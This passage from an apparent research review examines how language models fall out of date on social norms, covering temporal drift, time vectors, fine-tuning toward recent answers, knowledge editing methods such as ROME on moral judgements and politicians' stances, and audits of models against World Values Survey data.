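Hate speech has the largest loss and is the only one of these tasks that involves a norm, because people have to judge which remarks are unacceptable. This is weak evidence that norms age fastest, because the test posts come from the eleven days immediately after the training posts, and ideas about hateful speech can hardly have changed in that time.

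Ushio and Camacho-Collados trace the loss to events. Many of the posts were about contestants on *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian television show, and a model trained on other posts from the same days could tell ordinary complaints about a contestant from hateful ones. The older training set also contained a smaller share of hateful posts. When the researchers equalized that share across the two training sets, the relative gain from using posts from the same period shrank from 5.2% to 3.1%. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about changing norms. To measure a changed norm, researchers would have to ask people in different years to label the same posts.

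Its result on pretraining is more relevant. Some of the ten models had been pretrained on text from the test period. On the three tasks where they could be compared with the other models, they lost about as much performance on the two involving names, and somewhat more on identifying topics. Recent labelled examples did help. Margatina and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kelvin Luu and others, which similarly concluded that adapting a model to newer text is no substitute for labelled data from the right period. If this carries over to judgements about manners, recent ratings from people would help more than another year of web pages, but that is an extrapolation from small classifiers to chatbots, and from television to etiquette.

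### Discarding answers that have probably expired

Some updating methods assume that somebody has already identified which facts changed. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, avoid this by predicting how long each fact will last. If a model learned an answer m years ago, they reduce its confidence in the answer to

c(m) = c × P(d ≥ m),

where c is the original confidence and d is the predicted lifespan of the fact. Suppose a model is 80% confident about a football club's coach, its information is three years old, and there is a 40% chance that such an appointment lasts at least three years. Its confidence falls to 32%. The system can then decline to answer or run a search.

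Training the predictor to estimate how long facts last requires many examples of facts that began and ended. Zhang and Choi took over 11,000 from Wikidata and more from news reports that mention durations, such as a goalkeeper's 12-month contract. The predictor came within three years of the true lifespan for 65% of the changing facts in a set of real search questions, compared with 11% for always guessing the average lifespan.

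The next test used 322 questions, 157 of which had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018. A model from 2018 got 36.0% right when graded against the 2018 answers and 17.4% against the 2021 answers, but its confidence did not drop to match. The lifespan adjustment cut the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 26.5 points to 13.1, without changing its answers. In a further experiment, the system ran a search only when a fact had probably expired. It searched for 46% of the questions and got 20.5% right, slightly more than when it always searched.

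To measure a norm's lifespan, someone must first decide how much approval of the new behaviour counts as the end of the old norm. The method could instead predict how long a survey figure stays within five points of the truth. The predictor could be trained on long survey series, though these would provide hundreds of examples rather than thousands.

Such a predictor would also fail when opinion is about to change quickly. If trained on American opinion about same-sex relations up to 1990, it would have predicted that the latest figure would stay accurate for a very long time, just before acceptance began to rise rapidly. Zhang and Choi acknowledge the same weakness for facts, since a kind of fact that usually lasts ten years may change after one.

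After discarding an answer, a system needs somewhere to look up the new one. Lazaridou and colleagues found that a model a year out of date answered questions about news articles as well as a current model when the relevant article came with the question. *RAG or Learning?* (2026), a study of changing facts, likewise assumes access to an up-to-date store of entries, each with a subject, relation, object and timestamp. Such a store could hold survey results, but for most everyday manners the search would turn up conflicting etiquette columns.

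### Adding the difference between two periods

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, treat a period as a direction in which a model's weights can move. They start from a pretrained model with weights θ(pre) and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further, on text from a single year t. The difference between the new and old weights is the "time vector" for that year:

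τ(t) = θ(t) − θ(pre).

Adding the vector back to the pretrained model shifts it towards year t. Vectors for neighbouring years are similar, so the researchers tried blending two of them to reach the years between. For years j and k, the blend is

ατ(j) + (1 − α)τ(k),

where α runs from 0 to 1. In one task, a model had to classify political affiliation in data from 2015 to 2020. Models trained only on the first or the last year scored about 69 and 70 (out of 100) on the years between. A simple average of their two vectors scored 78 without any training on those years, and models trained on the right year scored 83. Blending helped much less with predicting news text.

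They also updated a task for which they had labelled examples only from an old year j. Writing τ for the vectors of the task model and λ for those of models trained on ordinary text, the estimate for the new year k is

τ(k) ≈ α₁τ(j) + α₂λ(k) − α₃λ(j).

The last two terms add whatever changed in ordinary text between the years. Adding them improved results on later years in the larger models, especially when the gap was long. But scaling up the old task vector, without adding anything from the new year, also helped on many tasks, so some of the improvement was unrelated to time.

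Of the five methods, this one fits gradual change best. If approval rises from 45% to 55%, a figure halfway between is a sensible estimate for the years between, but no mayor corresponds to the midpoint between the weights for two mayors. Political affiliation is closer to norms than anything else in these papers, because it depends on how groups talk rather than on a single record. The result is evidence against the idea that only discrete facts can be updated with little compute, although a model can classify people's politics correctly without knowing what they consider acceptable.

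Blending assumes that change ran in one direction. American acceptance of same-sex relations rose and then fell back between 2016 and 2026, so a blend of the two end years would probably miss the peak. Blending also fails to produce one model good for every period. When Nylund and colleagues averaged the vectors for all years, the political classifier scored 61, while a model trained on all the years together scored 79.

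A time vector contains everything that differs between two years' text, including topics and vocabulary, so nobody knows which part of it, if any, encodes a norm. More recent work looks for smaller parts of the model. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) identified particular attention heads, components that pass information between words, that models use to recall facts from a given year. Disabling these heads damaged recall of time-specific facts but left other abilities intact, and adjusting them changed the answers. The experiments covered only factual knowledge, so it is unclear whether the same heads affect a model's answers about manners in 1990.

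### Training a model to answer as of its latest year

A model may already contain the current answer and still give an older one. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, tested this with 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables. Each question had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, and each answer counted as correct only between its start and end dates. The responses of Llama 2, an open model, best matched the answers of 2019, even though its training data ended in September 2022.

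The researchers tried three ways to make the model give answers current as of 2022. The first was a prompt that included a few sample questions and ended "as of year 2022, the answer is". The second was fine-tuning on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers and no mention of dates. They picked questions the model could already answer correctly at least some of the time, so that it would learn which of its answers to prefer rather than learn new facts. The third, adaptive fine-tuning, trained the model on the latest answer it seemed to know for each question.

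| Version of Llama 2 | Score on 2022 answers | Score on the best-matching year |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt naming 2022 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 57.9 |

The right-hand column shows the score when an answer counts as correct if it was correct in any year since 2000. That score barely changed, while the score for 2022 rose by up to 62%, so the model had mostly learned to choose later answers from those it already knew. Fine-tuning on answers from random years did not produce this shift. Fine-tuning on answers from 2010 multiplied the score for that year by 2.8, so the method could also shift the model towards earlier answers.

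Zhao and colleagues also used a score that gives partial credit for old answers:

max over i of F(i) × 0.8^|i − j|,

where F(i) is the F1 score against the answer of year i and j is the target year. An answer three years out of date gets about half marks. With a norm that has risen and fallen back, this score could treat a model that is ten years behind as fully up to date.

Applying the method directly to norms would require several thousand questions with known answers for the target year, but survey archives might provide only hundreds. The model would also need to have learned the newer norm in pretraining, which is likely for well-covered issues such as same-sex marriage and less likely for how to reply to wedding invitations.

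The fine-tuned model did well on questions unlike those it had trained on, which suggests that it had acquired a general preference for recent answers. If that preference extended to norms, a developer could make a model's advice on manners more current by training it on facts with known dates, such as office-holders and sports results, which are cheap to collect. However, Zhao and colleagues tested only short factual answers in English and left other tasks to future work.

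### Two notions of the current year

Updating methods built for factual questions might also work for social norms, but this depends on a model having a single sense of time that affects everything it writes. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tests whether the year a model states when asked matches the year its verb tenses imply. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model will probably continue with "was", and given "In 2040 there", with "will". The implied year is the first in which "is", "are" and "will" together become more likely than "was" and "were". In 13 pretrained models, it fell within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average.

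The two years come from different stages of training. Models learn the tenses in pretraining, from ordinary sentences, hardly any of which include the current year, and learn to state the year in post-training.

The researchers then tried to move both the year the model stated and the year its tenses implied to a new target. They fine-tuned a version of the small OLMo 2 model to take the year from a standing instruction, "The current year is", followed by a number. Over 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, it stated the right year in 94.6% of cases, but its tenses matched in only 1.7%. The year implied by the tenses stayed between 2019 and 2030, so the few matches must have been targets already close to it.

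Next they changed the training examples. For each of eight models, they added a fixed number to every four-digit number in the post-training data, which moved all the dates by the same amount. They also tried editing the weights directly, with one edit aimed at the stated year and another at the tenses. The table shows the results of shifted training and of the edit aimed at tenses:

| Target year | Stated year after shifted training | Tense year after shifted training | Tense year after the tense edit |
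|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2020 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 | 2020 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2040 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2022 | 2223 |

Shifted training brought the tenses exactly to the target year in one of eight models. This count slightly understates the effect, because the tenses also came within a year of the 2041 target and moved most of the way to the 2058 target. But they did not move back in time at all. The model with a target of 1988 gave the year as 1988 but used tenses as if it were 2020.

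Prompts had mixed effects on other models. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, a prompt changed the stated year every time but the tenses in only 1.1% of cases. In the 27-billion-parameter version, it changed the tenses in 53.3%. In Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it changed the tenses more often (39.9%) than the stated year (23.1%). The low figure for OLMo 2 therefore does not hold for all models, but no model came close to changing both reliably.

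The study did not test norms, but it is relevant by analogy because models learn both tenses and manners from many sentences that never state the rule. The researchers conclude more generally that concepts deeply rooted in pretraining resist later changes. If manners behave like tenses, a model told that it is 2026 could state the year correctly and still give advice suited to 2020. Zhao and colleagues found that naming the year in a prompt changed many factual answers, so not everything learned in pretraining resists change in this way. Norms could follow either pattern, which is why some audits include the survey year in their questions about values.

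The last column of the table weakens the idea that knowledge resists updating simply because it is diffuse. An edit aimed at the tenses moved the year they implied to within six years of every target, and matched five of the eight exactly. The stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023, so even this method didn't move both. Knowledge that was diffuse in the training text had become compact in the model. In a larger version of OLMo 2, the researchers found that a single direction in the model's internal activity controlled the choice of tense.

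The edit worked because the researchers could write out the right answer for any year. Years before the target take the past tense and later ones don't, a rule no English speaker disputes. They gave the editing method a list of years with the correct tense for each, and the model applied the pattern to sentences outside the list. For the wedding norm, someone would first have to decide what belongs on the list, and about half the country would object to that decision.

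## Experiments with editing single judgements

In knowledge editing, the updater chooses a single item to change. Researchers developed the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), to edit facts about named people, places and things. Two benchmarks from 2026 test it and several other methods on moral judgements and politicians' opinions.

### How ROME replaces a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents a fact as the usual triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object, for example changing Seattle to Paris.

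They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls such facts. They added random noise to the model's representation of the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. Then they restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts, restoring states in the middle layers (layers are the model's successive stages of processing) had a strong effect at the last part of the subject's name.

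ROME treats a matrix of weights W in one of these layers as a lookup table. The layer turns the subject's name into a list of numbers k, called the key. Multiplying the key by W gives a second list, the value v, which later layers use to recall what the model associates with the subject. An edit takes three steps:

1. Compute the subject's key k\*, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name.
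2. Search for a value v\* that makes the new object likely but hardly affects how the model completes "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*.

The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The term v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the value the edit needs and the value the matrix currently gives. C summarises the keys found in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse directs the change away from keys that are common there. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the edited subject gets the new value. Any other key k gets a fraction of the same change:

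(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*.

If this fraction is 0 for another building, the edit does not change that building's value. If it is 0.3, the building's value moves by 30% of the change meant for the Space Needle. An edit can therefore affect a different subject whose key is too similar, or miss the intended subject when the wording of a question produces a different key.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 edits from CounterFact, a dataset they built. Each edit replaces a true object with a false one. After editing, the new object was more probable than the old one in 100% of direct prompts and 96.4% of reworded ones. For similar subjects whose object should not have changed, the old object was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. But ROME changes only one fact at a time, and only in one direction, so a model edited to complete "The Space Needle is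 in" with "Paris" may still name the Space Needle when asked for Seattle's famous landmark.

### Editing moral judgements

The wedding norm can be written in this format as (turning down a wedding invitation by text message, is considered, rude), with "acceptable" as the new object. Ripa and Davies (2026) tested over 1,200 edits of this kind in *CounterMoral*. Each consists of an action, a verb and a judgement. One edit changes the judgement in "confessing to a mistake demonstrates accountability" to "self-incrimination". The edits are divided equally among four ethical theories: deontology, which judges actions by rules; utilitarianism, which judges them by their effects on well-being; virtue ethics, which looks at character; and care ethics, which looks at relationships.

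GPT-4 wrote most of the dataset, including ten rewordings of each action and ten of each verb. Ripa and Davies then applied five techniques to GPT-2 XL and measured how often the new judgement became the model's top prediction:

| Technique | What it changes | Original wording | Reworded verb | Reworded action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The weights of one layer | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
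| LoRA | Small sets of extra weights added to the model | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ROME | One matrix in one layer | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| SERAC | Nothing in the model; a second model answers questions related to the edit | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| IKE | Nothing in the model; the prompt includes examples of the edit | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Every technique except fine-tuning could make the model repeat the new judgement in the original wording. ROME did poorly when the action was reworded because Ripa and Davies computed the key from the last part of the action phrase. "Owning up to an error" means much the same as "confessing to a mistake" but ends in different words, so it produces a different key and gets only part of the change.

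The failure also occurs with plain facts. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes editing a model to give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited model answered "English" when the prompt named her, but "French" when the prompt identified her by one of her films. CounterFact's rewordings keep the subject's name, which helps explain ROME's high score there.

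Ripa and Davies suggest, based on LoRA's success, that moral reasoning may be spread more widely across a model's weights than factual knowledge. Their results can't establish this, because they didn't edit any facts under the same conditions. LoRA may be better than ROME at handling subjects without a fixed name, whether or not they involve morality.

Two smaller experiments suggest how editing might work with a larger model or more edits. With Llama 2, a model of seven billion weights, ROME scored 0.47 on reworded actions, compared with 0.30 for GPT-2 XL on the same 120 edits. The researchers also used MEMIT, a successor to ROME, to make 300 edits at once for each theory. The new judgement was the top prediction 93% of the time in the original wording but only 26% of the time when the action was reworded. The 93% is encouraging because anyone updating a model's social norms would need to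 make hundreds of edits, but the 26% means that most users who described the situation in their own words would still get the old judgement.

### Did the edits affect anything else?

CounterMoral found almost no side effects. For each edit, Ripa and Davies took ten prompts about other actions to which the old judgement should still apply, and measured how much the edit changed the probability of a judgement. The average change was 0.0027 or less for every technique.

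This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an absolute change in probability is bound to be small if the initial probability was small. If a model gives "accountability" a 0.002 probability of coming next, an edit that halves that probability changes it by only 0.001. Ripa and Davies themselves consider this part of the test limited.

By contrast, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* that a single edit to one moral judgement or choice in a newer open model could shift its answers across many other moral scenarios. Someone who only wanted to make a model's answers more accepting of text messages at weddings might therefore change its answers on other matters too, and would have to test for this.

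### How far CounterMoral resembles real norm change

Ripa and Davies did the research in 2024, but their main model, GPT-2 XL, dates from 2019. It completes text and was never post-trained as an assistant, so it has little conduct to update. Getting it to put "creativity" after "cheating on an exam illustrates" shows that a technique can change the next word, but gives little idea of what a current chatbot would advise a student to do.

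The edits are also odd. Few societies are coming to see confession as self-incrimination or the keeping of promises as "self-rigidity". One edit replaces "biodiversity" with "tourism" as the thing that funding wildlife conservation protects, but it can protect both, so people can accept the new judgement without giving up the old one. Ripa and Davies chose unusual judgements on purpose, reasoning that a technique able to install these could also make the changes people would want. That is a fair test of a technique's strength, but a real change in a norm is usually a shift in how many people in a particular place accept something, and CounterMoral's edits specify neither a date nor a community.

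It is also unclear whether the model held the original judgements. Ripa and Davies compared the probabilities of the old and new judgements before editing and found them about equal for care ethics and virtue ethics. In those cases the edit created a preference where the model had hardly any, which is probably easier than changing an established one.

Factual benchmarks share part of this problem. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes that the new object in CounterFact is always false, so the test measures how well a method replaces truths with falsehoods. Updating a model means replacing falsehoods with truths. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistake. If that also holds for norms, CounterMoral may make updating look easier than it is.

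### Editing politicians' recorded opinions

A politician's stance on an issue falls between a plain fact and a norm. Anyone can check it against votes and speeches, as they would a fact. But a model has learned many other things that support it, such as the politician's party, allies and past campaigns, whereas few other facts about a city depend on who its mayor is. Norms have even more such connections, because a model learns what is polite from countless stories, complaints and pieces of advice.

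Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, built a benchmark from 2,178 recorded stances of 261 American public figures. They kept only stances that their two test models, versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral with seven to eight billion weights, could already recall. Each edit reversed one stance, for example from opposing a tax to supporting it. They were concerned that somebody could use such edits to spread false claims about a candidate.

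The experiments compared eight methods: ROME, four kinds of fine-tuning, and three that adjust the model's internal activity as it writes without changing its weights. Another model scored each answer 0 if it didn't clearly state the new stance, 1 if it stated the new stance with no evidence or unsuitable evidence, and 2 if it stated the new stance and gave evidence that supported it.

No method averaged above 1.3 on direct questions. ROME scored 0.99 with Llama and 1.30 with Mistral, and the three methods that adjust internal activity scored between 0.08 and 0.54. After one edit, Mistral falsely stated that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership. It then called this "a bit misleading" and described her support for gun control. Llama made the same statement and gave no evidence. Both kinds of answer score 1, so the averages don't show how often a model cited evidence for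 the old stance.

The edits also failed more often when the model had to consider evidence. Llama edited with ROME picked the new stance 94.5% of the time when asked to choose from a list. When it first had to analyse the evidence briefly, it chose the new stance and gave a matching analysis only 33.0% of the time. For Llama edited with LoRA, the rates were 60.6% and about 1%, respectively. Edited models tended to return to the original stance when a user challenged the new one.

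Spillover was severe in this test. Cao and colleagues asked about the same politician's other stances, which no edit had targeted, and graded the answers the same way against the true record. The average score was 1.73 for the original Llama and 0.08 after a ROME edit. Since every answer scores 0, 1 or 2, at least 92% of the edited model's answers must have failed to give the true stance clearly. The edit seems to have damaged much of what the model could say about the politician.

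A norm edited in this way might fail similarly. A model might say that declining a wedding invitation by text message is now acceptable, then explain that hosts go to great trouble and deserve a letter. That explanation supports the old rule, and the user might well act on it.

But a true update should be easier to support with evidence than these edits. The new stances were false, so there was no real evidence for them, and a model that gave none was in one respect behaving well. A politician who really changed position would leave speeches and votes that a model could learn from. The old votes would still be on record, so a good answer would mention both positions and say when the change came. A norm that really changed would also leave new evidence, though seldom with a clear date.

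### The same failures with plain facts

Many of these problems also occur when researchers edit ordinary facts, so they can't by themselves show that norms are different. Hase and colleagues tested fact editing in an artificial world, where they could calculate what else an edit should change. They trained a small model, with 83 million weights, on sentences about people and places adapted from Wikidata. The sentences were built so that the place where a person studied affects which jobs they are likely to have. The researchers used a statistical model fitted to the same sentences to calculate the right answers after each edit.

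In one edit, the researchers changed where a woman named Grace Stone Coates had studied. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model didn't make this inference. Across all the edits that should have changed a related answer, the model always stated the edited fact correctly but got the related answer right only 1% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

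*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical reason for such failures. An edit specifies the answer to one question. Many settings of the weights would produce that answer, but they can give different answers to other questions. The setting the model ends up with depends on its existing weights and on details of the editing method, such as the size of each adjustment. Success on the edited question therefore doesn't guarantee success on any other.

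They also found that newer chat models often get related answers right anyway. Suppose an edit makes Andy Burnham the British prime minister and a user asks where the prime minister was born. If φ₁ is the model's recall of who holds an office and φ₂ its recall of where people were born, the answer is

φ₂(φ₁(prime minister)).

The edit only has to change φ₁, because the model already has φ₂ and can work through the two steps in its reply. Ye and colleagues asked edited models multi-step questions of this kind in ordinary chat messages. Editing with ROME raised the accuracy score of the nine-billion-weight Qwen 3.5 from 6.4 to 65.8 out of 100. Most of the edited model's answers were either fully right (56.7%) or fully wrong (24.2%).

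The newer result weakens the claim that editing works badly for everything, because chat models can now apply many edited facts to new questions, even with older editing methods. But spillover remains a problem. When Ye and colleagues tested the ROME-edited models on text completion, the models rated the new object as more probable than the right answer in 51% to 67% of prompts about other attributes of the same subject.

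### What is still harder about norms

Chat models might reason from an edited norm in the same way. If a user asks whether to be offended that a cousin declined by text, a model could recall that this is now acceptable and conclude there is no reason to take offence. Neither CounterMoral nor Ye and colleagues tested this. Such reasoning would help only when the model recalls the norm, which it may not do when a user asks for help drafting a reply.

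Rewording is a more serious problem for norms than for facts because actions don't have proper names. Most questions about Andy Burnham or the Space Needle contain the name, and an edit can attach to it. People describe turning down an invitation in many ways, often without mentioning the rule, as in "I can't make it on Saturday, can you write something to my cousin?" LoRA's results suggest that better methods can handle rewordings of the action, but CounterMoral didn't test requests where the action is only implied.

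Choosing the new object is also harder. Hase and colleagues point out that a model can express 80% confidence either by giving an answer with 80% probability or by saying that it is 80% sure, and that an editor may adjust the wrong one. Norms involve another percentage, the share of people who approve. If an editor set the probability of "acceptable" to 55% to match the invented country's survey, the model would tell 55% of users that a text message is fine and the rest that it is rude, and it might never mention that opinion is divided. The editor could write in the survey result instead, but that would update the model's knowledge of the norm without determining how the model acts on it.

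The largest remaining difficulty is deciding what else should change. If declining by text message becomes acceptable for weddings, it isn't clear whether the same goes for funerals, or for a guest who cancels on the morning of the wedding. Facts can raise similar problems. Hase and colleagues ask how likely a newly discovered species is to be venomous once we learn that it is a vertebrate, and even experts might disagree. But biologists can eventually examine the animal, and after a change of prime minister anyone can look up where the new one was born. For manners, someone would have to survey people about each related case, and might still find them divided.

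Methods that update a whole period at once don't need a list of related cases, and training on statements of principle relies on the model to infer them. But anyone checking the results would still need to know what people think about those cases, such as funerals. For a fair comparison, researchers would take norms that surveys had measured before and after a change, and facts that changed over the same years, and edit both in the same current model. They would then score reworded questions and related cases the same way for both. Neither of the 2026 benchmarks does this, so the evidence that norms are harder to edit still comes mostly from the difficulty of specifying the edit, and much less from measured differences in how models respond.

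## Audits of current models against surveys of people

In an audit, researchers ask a finished model what people in some country think, then compare its answers with a survey of those people. This tests the model as people use it, after any work developers do to keep it current, but it can't show which stage of training made the model outdated.

### Placing countries on a map of values

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) introduced the distinction between snapshot alignment and change alignment and measured both in four recent models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. It compared the models with the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about their values in waves since 1981. The comparison covered 40 countries with at least three surveys between 1999 and 2023, including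 one in the seventh and latest wave.

Ten of the survey's questions place each country on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a chart social scientists use to compare national values. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and uses questions about God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and the qualities children should learn at home. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and political participation. It uses questions about homosexuality, trust, happiness, petitions and national priorities.

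The researchers asked each model what share of a population would choose each answer. They asked every question ten times and averaged the results. One version of the prompt named neither a country nor a year, another named only the country, and a third named both.

They then turned each average answer m into a standard score,

z = ±(m − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation among all survey respondents, and the sign makes higher scores more secular or more self-expressive. A country's position on an axis is the average of its scores there. For example, the question about homosexuality has a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), with μ = 3.58 and σ = 3.21. If a country's average answer rises from 3.6 to 5.2, its score rises by 0.5. This is one of five scores on the self-expression axis, so the country moves 0.1 units along it. The average country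 is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

| Model | Distance from latest survey | Latest survey is the closest | Average lag | Median lag | Share of real change shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 56% of countries | 4.5 years | 0 years | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 58% | 4.7 years | 0 years | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 42% | 6.0 years | 5.5 years | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 36% | 7.0 years | 6.0 years | 45% |

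All results except those in the last column come from prompts that named only the country. The distances show fairly good snapshot alignment. When the prompt didn't name the country, the models were 0.49 to 0.62 units from the country's latest position, so naming it removed most of the error. The models placed Iran most accurately and Thailand least accurately, and four of the five largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia.

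### How old is the models' picture?

Daryani and colleagues estimated the lag by finding the survey of a country that was closest to a model's placement of it, then counting the years from that survey to the country's latest one. They left out four countries whose values had hardly changed. The average lag was 4.5 to 7.0 years, depending on the model. The latest surveys date from about 2019 on average, so at face value Claude's picture of a typical country dates from about 2012.

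These averages probably overstate how old the models' information is. No placement can be closest to a survey that hasn't happened yet, so the lag is never negative, and any random error adds to it. Picking one of each country's three or four surveys at random would select the latest survey for 30% of countries and give an average lag of about eight years. Claude's figures, 36% and 7.0 years, are only slightly better than chance. Gemini and Qwen did much better.

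The models' errors were also large compared with the distances that countries moved between surveys. Claude's placements were on average almost as far from the latest survey (0.180 units) as from the one before (0.184). Most countries became more secular and more self-expressive over these two decades, so an outdated model should place them too low on both axes. Three models did place countries slightly too close to the traditional end, but Claude, GPT and Qwen placed them too far towards self-expression. Some of the apparent lag must therefore be ordinary error about what countries are like.

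Naming the year of the latest survey barely helped, changing the average distance from the surveyed position by less than 0.01 units in every model. The researchers note that a prompt with no year already implies the present, so adding a recent year shouldn't change much. But if a model had learned the latest values and was giving older ones by default, naming the year should have made its answers more current, as it did for dated facts in Llama 2, an older model.

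### How much of the change do models show?

Measuring change alignment requires answers for several years, so the researchers used the prompts that named both the country and the year of each survey. They divided the distance between a model's first and last positions for a country by the distance the country really moved. For the ten countries that had moved in a clear direction, including Germany, Turkey and Brazil, the models showed between 45% and 68% of the real change.

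The models overstated the change in the four countries that had hardly changed. Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus moved a median of 0.10 units in the surveys, and between 0.11 and 0.17 in the models. Four countries are too few to prove much, but this is what one would expect if models applied moderate modernisation to every country.

A model that did this would get the direction right for most countries without having learned anything about their individual histories. Daryani and colleagues checked for this with a shuffling test. They split each country's path into steps from one survey to the next and, for each step, took the cosine of the angle between the model's movement and the real movement over the same years. The cosine is 1 if both point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. They averaged the cosines, then shuffled the model's steps among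 the periods and averaged again. The "timing signal" is the average cosine in the right order minus the average for shuffled orders.

Suppose a country moved only towards secular values between 2006 and 2012, and only towards self-expression between 2012 and 2018. A model that shows these two steps in the right order has an average cosine of 1. If the steps are swapped, each is at right angles to the real one and the average is 0. The average over both orders is 0.5, so the timing signal is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If another model moves the country diagonally in both periods, each step is 45 degrees off and the average cosine is 0.71 in either order. Its timing signal is therefore 0, even if it has the country's 2018 position right.

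The signals were weak: 0.12 for Gemini, 0.09 for Claude, 0.05 for GPT and 0.00 for Qwen. Only Gemini's and Claude's differed reliably from zero, and Claude's only just. Most countries had just three surveys, which gives two steps between surveys and only two possible orders for them. In the 14 countries with four surveys, the signal rose to 0.20 for Gemini, 0.16 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT, while Qwen's stayed near zero. Qwen had shown the largest share of the real change, so a model can get the size of a country's change about right without any sign that it has learned when the change happened.

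Because a cosine ignores the length of a step, the test shows only whether a model has learned when a country changed direction. If a country moved in a straight line but nearly all of the movement came after 2012, the test wouldn't show whether a model put the change in the right period.

The largest changes of direction were reversals in six countries (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe), where values moved one way and then turned back by at least 129 degrees. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. Of the 24 cases (six countries in each of four models), only four passed: Japan in Claude and GPT, Indonesia in GPT, and Jordan in Gemini. Claude also turned sharply at the right survey for Zimbabwe, but covered only 19% of the distance.

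Even the sharp turns are weak evidence that the models had learned about these reversals. Seven of the 24 turns were at least 120 degrees, including those that covered too little distance. If the models' steps pointed in random directions, a third of the turns, or eight, would be that sharp.

### An earlier audit that found models up to date

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, concluded that models match contemporary opinion best. They also used the World Values Survey, with 75 questions that appeared in waves 5, 6 and 7. Their prompts for this comparison named neither a country nor a year. They scored the match between a model's answers and a country's as the average over all questions of

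1 − WD / (N − 1),

where N is the number of answer options and WD is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people would have to move along the scale to turn one set of answers into the other. If 10% of people would have to move by two options on a five-point scale, WD is 0.2 and the score is 1 − 0.2/4 = 0.95. For the models in this comparison, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the average score was highest for wave 7.

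This result is compatible with the lags in the later audit, partly because an average over countries can differ from the result in most of them. For example, a model might place one country 0.10 units from its position in the latest survey and 0.30 from its position in the previous one, and place two other countries 0.20 from the latest and 0.18 from the previous. The model is then closer to the latest survey on average, at 0.17 against 0.22, but closer to the previous survey for two of the three countries. Daryani and colleagues found that all four models matched the latest survey best on average, but that Claude and GPT were closer to an earlier survey in most countries.

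Liu and colleagues included only countries that a model already matched well, which left five to eight per model. For GPT-5, these were Argentina, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uruguay. They chose the countries using wave 7 data, which favors wave 7 because a country whose latest answers happened to resemble the model's was more likely to be included.

A prompt that names no country measures whose views a model's default answers resemble. If Japanese opinion moved towards GPT-5's default answers, the match with Japan would improve over the survey waves even if GPT-5 had learned nothing about Japan. Liu and colleagues suggest that recent human feedback pulls models towards recent opinion. That could explain why default answers look more modern than answers about particular countries, but neither study tested this.

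### Testing one question at a time

A position on the map combines many questions, so errors on some of them can cancel out. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing each question separately. It uses 10,360 pairs of surveys in which people in the same country answered the same question in an earlier and a later year. The pairs cover 72 countries between 1985 and 2022 and come from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme. In France, for example, the share who strongly agreed that people worry too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs fell from 16.5% in 2010 to 3.0% in 2020.

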